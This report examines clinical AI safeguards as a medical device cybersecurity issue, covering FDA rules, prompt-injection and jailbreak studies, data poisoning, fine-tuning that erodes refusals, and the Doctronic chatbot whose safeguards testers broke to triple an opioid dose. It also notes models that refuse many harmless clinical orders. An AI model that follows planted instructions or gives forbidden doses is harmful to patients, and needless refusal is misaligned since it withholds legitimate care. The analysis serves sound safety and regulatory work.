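# Breakable AI Safeguards as a Medical Device Cybersecurity Problem

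## Clinical AI models, their safeguards and device cybersecurity

Hospitals and health companies now build clinical tools on foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models that also power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some of these tools guide patients through a treatment plan, while others summarise charts or answer clinicians' questions. Each model comes with safeguards, meaning anything intended to keep its behaviour within safe limits, but no developer has yet built safeguards that work every time. A user may get around them with prompts, text that the model reads may subvert them, and whoever runs the model may remove them.

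Medical device regulators have long dealt with products that nobody can fully secure. In 2015 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned hospitals about Hospira's Symbiq infusion pump. The American Hospital Association (2015) reported that an intruder on the hospital network could take control of the pump and change the dose. Billy Rios, an independent researcher, had found the weakness, according to *Hospira Symbiq Infusion System Vulnerability* (2015), an advisory archived by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The FDA knew of no patient injuries or intrusions at any hospital, but it still urged hospitals to switch to other pumps as soon as possible.

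Hospitals and regulators could treat a breakable safeguard in a clinical AI tool as they treat a security hole in an infusion pump. Device cybersecurity acts on weaknesses before anyone is harmed, through an established routine of looking for weaknesses, listing components, disclosing flaws and patching them. But this approach may not suit clinical AI. The pump's flaw lets in an outsider, whereas the person who defeats a chatbot's safeguard may be the patient it serves. Engineers can also usually trace a software flaw to particular code, while a foundation model's safety behaviour is spread across billions of parameters.

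### Foundation models and the layers around them

Developers train a foundation model on a very large body of text, images or other data, from which the model learns statistical relationships between words or pixels. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for the agency's outside advisers, notes that developers typically cannot know everything such a dataset contains and that one model can serve many products. The same model might underlie both a tool that identifies tumour tissue in a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the pathology report.

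The company that builds a clinical product usually did not train the model it uses. The model supplier develops the foundation model, the manufacturer is legally responsible for the finished device, and the hospital uses the device on patients. Some suppliers host the model on their own servers and sell access to it. Others publish the trained parameters of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter.

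The innermost safeguard is refusal training. After the main training, the supplier trains the model further on examples of requests it should decline and the answers it should give instead. This gives the model a strong tendency to refuse such requests but does not guarantee that it will, because it computes each reply from probabilities, and an unfamiliar request may produce an unexpected reply.

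The manufacturer also places standing instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of every conversation. For a diabetes tool, these might limit the model to the patient's own treatment plan and forbid it to suggest a dose. The model receives the instructions in the same stream of text as the patient's messages and any documents it reads, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish instructions from information.

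Filters are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that inspect a model's inputs or outputs and block whatever they classify as unsafe. They can miss unsafe content or block legitimate requests. A filter strict enough to catch every question about lethal doses will also block a toxicologist's questions about them.

The last layer sits outside the model, such as a dose cap in ordinary software or a pharmacist who must approve an order. UpDoc, an insulin-management app for adults with type 2 diabetes, has such a check. Patients can report glucose readings and symptoms by voice or text, a clinician sets the maximum dose and the rule for adjusting it, and a cloud application computes the insulin instruction from those settings. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the product, the changes that the FDA has authorised in advance must keep the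 dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose. In a design like this, a conversation that goes wrong cannot change how the dose is calculated, but it could in principle still supply a wrong glucose reading or garble the instruction before it reaches the patient.

Much of this stack is outside the manufacturer's control. *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), health law firm Hall Render's account of a recent FDA paper, explains that a third-party model may shape refusal behaviour and content policies while the manufacturer has little access to proprietary information about it. The model, prompts and guardrails can change after the product goes on sale.

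### Bypass, removal and erosion

A safeguard can fail in ways that call for quite different responses.

Bypass means getting a model to act against its safeguards through its inputs, without changing the model. In a jailbreak, the user does this. For example, a patient worried by a high reading might persuade an insulin assistant to name a dose above the maximum her doctor set. In prompt injection, the input comes from someone else. A clinician might ask for a routine summary of a referral letter, and the summarising tool might follow an instruction planted in the letter and leave out the patient's penicillin allergy.

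Removal is a deliberate change to a model or its settings that stops a safeguard from operating. It may be well intentioned. For example, an administrator might turn off a filter for the whole hospital after the emergency department complains that it blocks legitimate questions about overdoses. With an open-weight model, anyone who has the parameters can also change the model's own refusal behaviour.

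Safeguards can erode without anyone intending it. For example, a hospital might train a model further on its own discharge letters to improve the model's drafts. The model might then answer dosing questions that it used to refer to a pharmacist, and nobody would notice because the hospital tested only the letters. A supplier's update or a changed setting can have the same effect.

Hospital security staff would recognise bypassing a safeguard as an attack, and removing one as tampering or misconfiguration. When a safeguard erodes, there is no attacker, and the problem looks more like an ordinary quality defect.

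### When software is a medical device

The FDA says its job is to assure the safety, effectiveness and security of drugs, vaccines and medical devices, among other products. For many moderate-risk devices, the manufacturer must show before sale that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the FDA agrees, it "clears" the device through what is known as the 510(k) route. UpDoc obtained its clearance by comparison with d-Nav, an earlier insulin-management system. Novel products and the highest-risk ones go through other, generally more demanding reviews.

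A product's purpose determines whether the FDA has authority over it. Federal law counts an instrument, machine or similar article as a device if it is intended to diagnose a disease or other condition, to cure, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body, according to FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016). Software can meet this definition without any hardware.

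A foundation model on its own is generally not a medical device, because its supplier does not intend it for medical use, but a product built on it may well be one. Some health care products also fall outside the definition, commonly those for administrative work such as clinical documentation. The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told the trade publication MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools now on sale are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Their makers prefer uses that do not trigger the device rules.

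Sources conflict on whether the FDA has authorised any generative AI device yet. UpDoc describes its product as the first cleared device software with a language model that patients talk to directly. *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, a note by the law firm McGuireWoods, dates the clearance letter to 23 December 2025 and the company's announcement to 25 June 2026. Yet in September 2026 a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but no generative AI devices.

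The two statements may be compatible. In its 2024 briefing, FDA reserved the term "GenAI-enabled device" for products in which generative AI is integral to the output or functionality, and UpDoc's doses come from deterministic logic. The decision summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but never a language model. It records that the company's cybersecurity documentation was acceptable but does not mention refusal behaviour or filters. The clearance is therefore weak evidence that reviewers tested such safeguards.

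### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat could exploit. The definition in FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the agency's current advice to manufacturers, covers procedures, internal controls and human behaviour as well as faulty code. If a patient can get an insulin assistant to state a forbidden dose, the assistant would seem to have a vulnerability in this sense.

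An exploit occurs when a threat uses a vulnerability in a way that could affect the device's safety or essential performance. The Symbiq pump had a vulnerability, but the FDA knew of no exploit in any hospital. The FDA's 2016 guidance counts accidental exploits as well as intentional ones. This matters for conversational software because a confused patient can get past a safeguard without meaning to.

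A patch is a quick software repair. Developers usually distribute it as code that replaces existing code or is inserted into it, and they may later replace the patch with a better fix. The term describes repairs to AI safeguards less accurately. A supplier that learns of a bypass can add a filter or retrain the model, but retraining may block the reported wording while close variants still work.

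The goals of device security fit jailbreaks less well than its definitions do. The FDA lists five security objectives for devices, including those that contain AI: authenticity, authorisation, availability, confidentiality, and the ability to update and patch securely and promptly. A patient who logs in under her own name and jailbreaks her insulin assistant has not impersonated anyone, stolen anything or taken anything offline, though she has arguably exceeded her authorisation. The FDA's definition of cybersecurity also includes preventing "misuse", which could cover her case, although the people who drafted these terms plainly had intruders in mind.

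### How cybersecurity became part of device safety

The FDA issued its first guidance on cybersecurity in applications to market a device on 2 October 2014, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. It issued guidance for devices already on the market on 28 December 2016. There, the FDA reasoned that manufacturers cannot address every risk before sale because risks keep changing, so they must keep monitoring and repairing their products.

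In May 2017, WannaCry ransomware (malicious software that encrypts files, making the systems that need them unusable) hit hospital systems and medical devices around the world. In 2020, a ransomware attack forced a German hospital to divert patients. Researchers also found two families of flaws, URGENT/11 and SweynTooth, in components that many manufacturers had bought from other companies, so the same weakness appeared in a wide range of devices. A foundation model used in dozens of clinical products could spread a weakness in the same way.

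Congress then made part of the FDA's advice legally binding. A law of 29 December 2022 added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, effective 29 March 2023. The section applies to "cyber devices", roughly those that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A manufacturer applying to market one must submit information showing that it meets the section's cybersecurity requirements. These include maintaining processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and providing a software bill of materials, which lists the product's software components. Failure to maintain those processes is a prohibited act under federal law.

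The FDA has revised its premarket guidance several times since, most recently on 3 February 2026, partly to match a new quality management regulation that had taken effect the day before. In the current version, the agency acknowledges that no device "is, or can be, completely secure". Much of the case for extending device cybersecurity to AI safeguards depends on this point, because a regulator that demanded perfect security could not authorise any product built on a foundation model.

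Section 524B is legally binding, as are regulations such as the quality management rules and the rules on reporting deaths and injuries. FDA guidance is not binding, so "should" in a guidance document is a recommendation, and a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law. Guidance still matters in practice. For example, the decision summary for UpDoc lists the cybersecurity guidance among its references.

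The FDA's most direct treatment of generative AI, the discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (18 August 2026), has even less standing because it is neither draft nor final guidance. In it, the agency does not address whether it has the legal authority for the ideas it discusses. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper is clear that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device and cannot rely on the foundation model's record alone. The paper does not settle which functions count as devices.

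Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments. AI is among the FDA's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. That guidance may not come quickly. Covington points out that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the key guidance years later.

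### Three example deployments

The same rules bear very differently on different products, and three hypothetical ones make the contrast easier to follow.

The *dosing device* is an FDA-cleared assistant that helps people with diabetes adjust their insulin. Patients talk to a foundation model that its supplier hosts, and separate software calculates the dose from a plan that a clinician entered. The supplier may update the model on its own schedule, and the device's manufacturer may find out late. The device broadly resembles UpDoc, but its failures are invented and imply nothing about that product.

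The *records assistant* reads patients' charts and writes summaries for clinicians. Its vendor also uses a hosted model, sells the tool as administrative software and has never sought FDA clearance. The tool takes in text written by many people, including referral letters, scanned reports and patients' messages, so prompt injection is the main worry. A summary that omits an allergy can injure a patient regardless of the software's legal status.

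The *hospital-run model* is an open-weight model that a hospital has downloaded, fine-tuned (trained further) on its own records and installed on its own servers. Staff ask it about drugs and treatment protocols. No supplier can change the model without the hospital's knowledge, but a supplier also may not notice when something goes wrong or send a fix.

Control over the safeguards falls to different parties in each case.

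| Safeguard | Dosing device | Records assistant | Hospital-run model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Model supplier | Model supplier | Original developer, then the hospital through fine-tuning |
| Standing instructions | Manufacturer | Vendor | Hospital |
| Filters | Model supplier and manufacturer | Model supplier and vendor | Hospital, if it installs any |
| Checks outside the model | Manufacturer's dose calculator and the clinician's limits | The clinician who reads the summary | Whatever the hospital builds, and its staff |

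## How safeguards in clinical models fail, and how often

Most of the evidence on safeguard failures in medicine comes from experiments in which researchers tried to cause them by giving a model harmful requests or tampered inputs. Many report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the unsafe output, while others report the share that the model refuses. These rates depend on how skilled the attackers were, what they asked for and who or what judged the answers (often another AI model), so figures from different tests are rarely comparable.

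### Prompt injection in medical advice

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (JAMA Network Open, December 2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues simulated conversations between patients and chatbots and tampered with half of them. The main experiment used three lightweight models: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku.

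Each conversation had six turns. The patient described a complaint, went through an assessment and asked for treatment, and the model made its main recommendation at the fourth turn. A question about safety followed, and the model gave follow-up advice at the sixth turn. In the tampered conversations, software altered the patient's message at the third turn, before it reached the model, so the simulated patient had no part in the attack. The team ran 12 scenarios three times on each model, with and without tampering, for a total of 108 attacked conversations and 108 controls.

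Five clinicians on the team sorted the scenarios by how much harm the bad advice could do. Moderate harm meant recommending red ginseng for conditions such as diabetes, where it might delay proper care. High harm included recommending ginseng to a patient with rectal bleeding, or the opioid oxycodone for a cough. In the extremely high-harm scenarios, the models might recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman with nausea.

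An attack counted as successful if the model gave the unsafe recommendation at the fourth turn. This happened in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4%). GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave the unsafe recommendation every time. Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36 conversations and refused in all three attempts involving thalidomide.

Some news coverage misreports the study's headline success rate of 94.4%, which covers all cases at all three harm levels. *AI chatbot health advice is vulnerable to deliberately malicious prompts*, Milton's story for the Australian Science Media Centre, gives it as the rate for moderate-risk and high-risk cases. The study's other headline figure, 91.7%, is the rate the researchers give for extremely high harm (33 of 36 conversations).

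The paper's own tables do not fully support the second figure, 91.7%. The study lists five scenarios at the extremely high harm level, which should make 45 conversations, and four at the high level, which should make 36. The results instead give totals of 36 for extremely high and 45 for high. If the two labels were swapped, the rate for extremely high harm would be 42 out of 45, or 93.3%, a difference that hardly matters for safety.

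At the sixth turn, after being asked whether the drug was safe, the models still gave the bad advice in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations (69.4%). The rate was 39% for Claude 3 Haiku, 83% for GPT-4o-mini and 86% for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

In October 2025 the team also tried the thalidomide scenario on three of the most capable models then on sale, five times each. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed all five times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed four times, and in the fifth run it began to follow the planted text, then corrected itself. None of the 15 control runs produced the unsafe advice. With only five runs per model, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate of a model that failed every time is about 48% to 100%. The suppliers of all six models in the study now sell newer ones.

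The 94.4% rate applies only to conversations that the researchers tampered with, so it is not the chance that a patient gets dangerous advice. The study has no estimate of how often anyone tampers with real conversations. If, for illustration, it happened in one out of 10,000, injection would cause about one unsafe recommendation per 10,000 conversations. The control conversations, which had no tampering, produced unsafe recommendations in 4 out of 108 cases, or about 370 per 10,000. The real rate of ordinary errors may be far lower, because the team chose risky scenarios and four cases are too few for a reliable estimate. Still, if attacks are rare, most unsafe recommendations will come from conversations that nobody has tampered with.

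Attacks may come in clusters. Lee and colleagues modelled tampering inside the patient's web browser, which might happen through a compromised extension or plug-in. One compromised extension could affect everyone who had installed it, including many patients using the same product on the same day. An average over all conversations would hide such a cluster.

The experiment also left out most of the layers of protection a clinical product should have. It tested general-purpose models, and no clinician reviewed the advice. The same attack on the dosing device would not change how it calculates insulin doses.

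### Earlier findings on images and records

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues had already found similar weaknesses in models that read medical images. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models in Oncology* (2024), they reported that instructions planted in the images could lead the models they tested to give harmful answers about cancer. Nature Communications published the work in 2025 as *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*. These models are now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but it established that images, as well as text, can carry an attack. A records assistant that reads scanned reports would therefore need protection against attacks in images too.

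Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024), most of them at the US National Institutes of Health, used real patient data to test two ways of manipulating models on three medical tasks, one through the model's inputs and the other through further training. Both proprietary and open models were vulnerable. Further training is closer to removing a safeguard than to bypassing it. In the published version, *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, the team warned that attackers could subtly alter a model's behaviour. A hospital might not notice such a change in everyday use.

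### What medical training does to refusals

Several teams have found that fine-tuning general-purpose models on harmless material is enough to erode their refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes models that initially complied with none of the harmful requests in a standard test. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, they complied with more than half. Choosing examples that conflicted less with the earlier safety training partly helped, cutting the attack success rate in one model from 83% to 54%.

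*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports the same effect in two older open-weight models, Llama 2 and Mistral, after fine-tuning on school mathematics, film-review sentiment and computer code, none of which related to safety. The researchers regard the loss as forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier learning, and they tested training methods meant to prevent it. Others suspect that refusal training is shallow and changes only a small part of the model's behaviour, which later training can easily disturb.

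A filter can catch openly harmful training examples, but *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that harmless examples that weaken safety look like any others and pass through. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own discharge letters could check every letter for dangerous content, find none, and still end up with a less cautious model.

According to *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026), researchers have seen this erosion when adapting models to biomedicine, finance and law. But medical training does not always make a model less safe. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Each model controlled a robot attendant in a simulated patient room and received 270 harmful orders, such as to give one patient the medication labelled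 for another. The researchers gave the orders without disguising them or trying to trick the models, then used another AI model to judge how often the responses broke the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics.

Seven of the 14 medical models had lower violation rates than their counterparts. On average the rate fell by 3.4 percentage points, which is well within what chance could produce, but there were consistent differences between model families. The UltraMedical models did better than the models they came from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models did worse. MedGemma, Google's medical model, did worse than its counterpart in the small version and better in the large one. A hospital therefore cannot tell from the label "medical" whether a model has a higher or lower violation rate than its counterpart.

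*The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs* reports more favourable results from the developers' tests of their own models. They added safety training to the medical training, then tested the models against ten styles of jailbreak. The attack success rate was below 9% for the two largest models, a clear improvement on the models they were built from. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly, but the rate for the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 17% to 22%.

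These results can be reconciled because the developers measured resistance to jailbreaks in text, whereas Nakao and Takemoto measured obedience to plain harmful orders in a hospital room. Safety training that covers one may do little for the other. The Aloe results suggest that developers who try to preserve refusals can succeed, at least in a large model. A hospital that fine-tunes a small model to save money, without including safety examples, is less likely to preserve them.

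### Medical, open-weight and proprietary models compared

Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) tested jailbreaks across a wider range of healthcare questions. Their benchmark, *CLINIC*, has 28,800 items in 15 languages and covers honesty, privacy and fairness as well as safety. For the jailbreak part, they counted how often each of 13 models refused to give unsafe medical answers. They grouped the languages by how much training text is available, with English and Spanish in the high group, Russian and Bengali in the middle, and Swahili and Nepali in the low group. The table gives the lowest and highest refusal rates within each kind of model, so higher figures are safer.

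| Kind of model | High-resource languages | Mid-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary (3 models) | 62–69% | 48–55% | 57–59% |
| Medical (3 models) | 39–40% | 35–36% | 42–43% |
| Small open-weight (3 models) | 45–49% | 44–52% | 45–70% |
| Large open-weight (4 models) | 38–54% | 24–55% | 24–61% |

The proprietary models refused most often in the high-resource languages, but even they gave unsafe answers to nearly a third or more of the attempts. The medical models refused less often than the small general-purpose ones in every language group. In Ghosh and colleagues' results for the high-resource languages, three of the four large open-weight models refused less often than every small one, and DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest refusal rate of all 13 models. These results do not support their description of large open-weight models as more robust to jailbreaks.

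The benchmark cannot show that medical training caused the medical models' weakness, because it does not compare each of them with the model it was built from. Nakao and Takemoto made that comparison and found no consistent effect. Medical models may instead start from weaker open-weight models. Some refusals may also reflect incompetence more than caution. The 70% in the last column belongs to a model with only about 1.5 billion parameters, which may not have understood the Swahili questions well enough to answer them.

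Nakao and Takemoto found a wider gap between proprietary and open-weight models. Across 72 models, the median violation rate was 23.7% for the proprietary ones and 72.8% for the open-weight ones. Individual models broke the ethical principles in 6.3% to 98.1% of cases. Larger and newer models tended to do better, which explains much of the difference between families of open-weight models. For a hospital choosing a model to run on its own servers, the model's age and size may matter more than its developer.

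The robot experiment also shows how hard it is to define a harmful order. One of the 270 orders tells the robot to raise the oxygen supply on a life-support machine immediately. A nurse might have a good reason to give this order, but from a stranger it would be dangerous interference. The model receives only the words. Orders to adjust devices or delay an emergency response were among those the models followed most often. Checking who is giving the order would probably help more than further refusal training.

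Reminders to behave responsibly lowered the average violation rate among the 17 worst models only from 90.1% to 84.6%. The same reminders made the small MedGemma model refuse 96.3% of harmless orders, up from 7%. A robot attendant that refuses nearly everything is useless on a ward, so a manufacturer that patches a safeguard by adding a warning to the standing instructions should test the model on both dangerous and ordinary requests.

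### Hosted and downloaded models

Where a model runs affects which of its safeguards can fail and who can respond. A supplier that hosts a model can put filters around it, watch for attacks, ban abusive users and change the model when it learns of a weakness. Customers normally cannot access the trained parameters. Downloaded models lack these protections. Anyone who has the parameters can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off the filters, and the developer cannot patch copies it no longer hosts, according to the December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests leading models.

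Stripping the safeguards from a hospital-run model takes access to its files or settings. Mainly the hospital's staff and contractors have that access, as would an intruder who got into its servers, but patients generally don't. The hospital may also download a copy that someone else has already altered. It can replace the model with a newer version itself, but only if it learns of a reason to.

Safeguards on a hosted model can still be removed or eroded. Some suppliers let customers fine-tune the model or use it with certain filters switched off, and AISI warns that these options introduce weaknesses that are hard to mitigate. The supplier's updates could also erode safeguards, a risk that a downloaded model avoids.

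An attacker could also corrupt a model before it reaches either kind of customer by planting false material in its training text, which is called data poisoning. Alber, Yang and colleagues reported in Nature Medicine in 2025 that replacing 0.001% of the training text with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors. The poisoned models still did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, so those tests would not have exposed the problem. This kind of poisoning damages the knowledge behind a model's answers and leaves its refusals intact. In October 2025, AISI published joint work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggesting that poisoning may be easier than researchers had believed. Like the injection experiments, these studies showed that an attack could work, but they did not establish whether anyone has poisoned a model in clinical use.

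### Whether bypass has become harder

The best defences have improved. AISI's red team, specialists who play the part of attackers, tested two leading models released six months apart for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of forbidden requests. The team took 10 minutes to find one that produced answers about biological weapons misuse in the first model, and more than seven hours in the second. But by December 2025, it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

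That improvement is concentrated in a few areas. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of AISI's red team, said that bypassing safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, and more capable models were not reliably harder to bypass. AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into building and testing them. A manufacturer therefore should not assume that upgrading to a more capable model will make its product harder to jailbreak.

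Results from 2026 are mixed. In February, AISI introduced an automated method that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems and could reduce the need for hours of expert work. Later that year, AISI found a universal jailbreak for hacking requests in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI made several updates in response, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reported that the newest ChatGPT at the time was broken in about six hours.

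In July 2026, the research group FAR.AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could be broken for less than $300 each, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. Holding in one group's tests does not make a model unbreakable, but AISI had not been able to report as good a result for any system seven months earlier. Because the four models differed so much, a manufacturer's choice of supplier now makes a real difference.

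None of these tests measured medical advice, and neither does the most recent index, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which appeared on 1 December. It measures whether models refuse harmful requests, including under common attacks, while still answering harmless ones. It deliberately starts with harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It tests open-weight models without added filters, since a motivated attacker would not install them. A high score is reassuring about weapons and child safety, but it is little evidence of whether an insulin assistant will name a forbidden dose.

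Medical requests may be harder to defend than requests about weapons. AISI observes that a category of misuse is easier to block when few people have a good reason to ask about it. Hardly anyone needs instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, but millions of people have good reasons to ask about insulin, opioids or drugs in pregnancy. Nakao and Takemoto found that within the Claude and Gemini families, the models that followed fewer harmful orders also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.6 refused a third of the harmless orders in their test.

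Medicine also shows some sign of progress. In the robot experiment, newer models, both proprietary and open-weight, followed fewer harmful orders. But the experiment used plain orders, and a model that refuses those may still comply when jailbroken. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, a November 2026 study in several medical centres, found every model it tested substantially vulnerable when researchers tried to make them generate disinformation. The models included DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of GPT-4o, both well behind current ones, so the study does not establish how today's best models would do.

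Safeguards have become harder to bypass in the best-defended hosted models, on the subjects their suppliers guard most closely. There is little evidence that they have become harder to bypass for medical advice, and open-weight models lag behind on every measure.

### The Doctronic case

In early 2026, a security firm broke the safeguards of Doctronic's medical chatbot, which the public was already using. Doctronic, a New York company, runs a telehealth service and sells AI tools for managing prescriptions. On 6 January, Utah announced a pilot in which Doctronic's system would renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called it the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about prescription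 renewals. Utah waived legal requirements that stood in the way, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

Mindgard, a London security company spun out of Lancaster University, tested Doctronic's public chatbot that same month. Its researchers got the chatbot to triple a dose of the opioid OxyContin, recommend methamphetamine as a treatment and repeat false claims about vaccines. Aaron Portnoy, the firm's chief product officer, told Axios that the targets were among the easiest he had ever broken. Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it has a commercial interest in such findings, but Doctronic did not deny that the chatbot produced these responses.

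Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* reported that Mindgard contacted Doctronic's support team about the flaws on 23 January and received an automated message two days later saying the issue was resolved. Mindgard wrote again on 27 January to say that the flaws were still there and that it planned to publish, but the ticket closed again two days later. Mindgard published its report in March and said the flaws persisted.

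Doctronic replied that Mindgard had tested the wrong system. MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* gives the fullest account of Doctronic's defence. Matt Pavelle, the company's co-chief executive, said that the Utah system was structurally different from the public chatbot. He said that it takes the patient's medications from medical records and can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed, at the same dose and from a fixed list of 190 drugs. It also checks each renewal against outside clinical databases and passes the case to a human physician if something looks abnormal.

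The company also pointed out that its programmes exclude controlled drugs such as OxyContin, regardless of what is said in a conversation. Pavelle argued that a researcher might persuade the chatbot to promise a prescription, but that the promise would not authorise one or affect any other user. Outside Utah, a licensed physician reviews every prescription before it goes out.

If the pilot works as Doctronic describes, its outer checks would stop the most alarming result in Mindgard's report from becoming a prescription. These checks, like the dose calculator in the dosing device, do not depend on the model refusing a request. The only public accounts of how well they work come from the company and the state. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, said his firm could not prove or disprove that a separate version of the chatbot existed. No outside tester has published an attempt to break the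 pilot system itself.

The defence also does not address two smaller risks. First, people using the public chatbot could act on bad medical advice without a prescription, for example by taking more of a drug they already had at home. Second, a manipulated conversation could distort the summary that a reviewing physician reads, as Axios noted. The physician would then be checking a prescription against a false account of the case. In Mindgard's test, the person who misled the chatbot was also the only one likely to be harmed by its advice. Any security assessment would have to decide separately whether such a person counts as an attacker.

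The state largely agreed with the company. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy told MedCity News that it had known about such risks before the pilot began and had built in several layers of protection, and that independent attack testing was valuable. About three months after the launch, the office posted an update on the Utah Department of Commerce's web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It acknowledged the report of "potential vulnerabilities under adversarial usage" and concluded that the pilot's protections substantially limited the likelihood of harm to typical users. It had received no reports of serious safety incidents from Doctronic or the public. Doctronic's own analysis rated the risk no higher than minor to moderate in cases where the system and the supervising clinicians had disagreed.

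This is one of the few records of how a clinical AI system has behaved with actual patients, and it is more encouraging than the simulations. But it covers only the first months of the pilot and rests on two monthly reports from the company. The pilot was also still in its first phase, when a licensed practitioner had to authorise every prescription. A clean record under those conditions may be due as much to the clinicians as to the safeguards, and it does not show how the system would perform once clinicians stop approving each renewal. By July, Utah's medical board wanted the pilot halted, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026).

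## Which clinical AI tools the device cybersecurity rules cover

The duties in section 524B apply to a clinical AI tool only if it is a medical device, it is also a cyber device, and someone had to apply to the FDA before marketing it. Mindgard got Doctronic's public chatbot to triple an opioid dose, but this did not by itself require Doctronic to respond as a medical device manufacturer would. Most disputes are about whether a tool is a device.

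### Intended use and the decision-support exclusion

The FDA applies device law separately to each function of a product, which its cybersecurity guidance defines as a distinct purpose of the product. A diabetes app might therefore have a function that is a device, such as calculating insulin doses, alongside one that is not, such as booking appointments.

A chatbot's purpose is harder to determine because people can ask it anything. Rachel Sher, a partner at the law firm Manatt, told Law360 that a court would have to decide whether the maker meant a bot to give real medical advice or only general guidance. Courts have so far done little to clarify that distinction. In 2024 Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors to give users personalised wellness recommendations. Dexcom said the feature needed no premarket submission, according to MedTech Dive. If a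 user jailbroke a feature like this into recommending an insulin dose, the feature would probably not become a device, because the company never intended that use.

Congress narrowed the definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 13 December 2016. As FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, the Act excluded certain software functions, including some that help clinicians make decisions about care. A decision-support function must meet four conditions to qualify, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* set out between them:

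- The manufacturer does not intend it to process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory-type tests, or patterns and signals from equipment such as a heart monitor.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports a health care professional, or makes recommendations to one, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It enables that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the manufacturer does not intend anyone to rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

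On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these conditions. The new version more explicitly allows software that offers a single recommendation, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. The FDA now treats urgency as an obstacle to independent review, since a clinician may have no time to check the software's reasoning. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still has not explained which decisions are "time critical". The guidance also does not address AI or tools for patients. The exclusion from the device definition covers only support for professionals, so decision support for patients and caregivers is generally a device, according to the training provider CITI Program.

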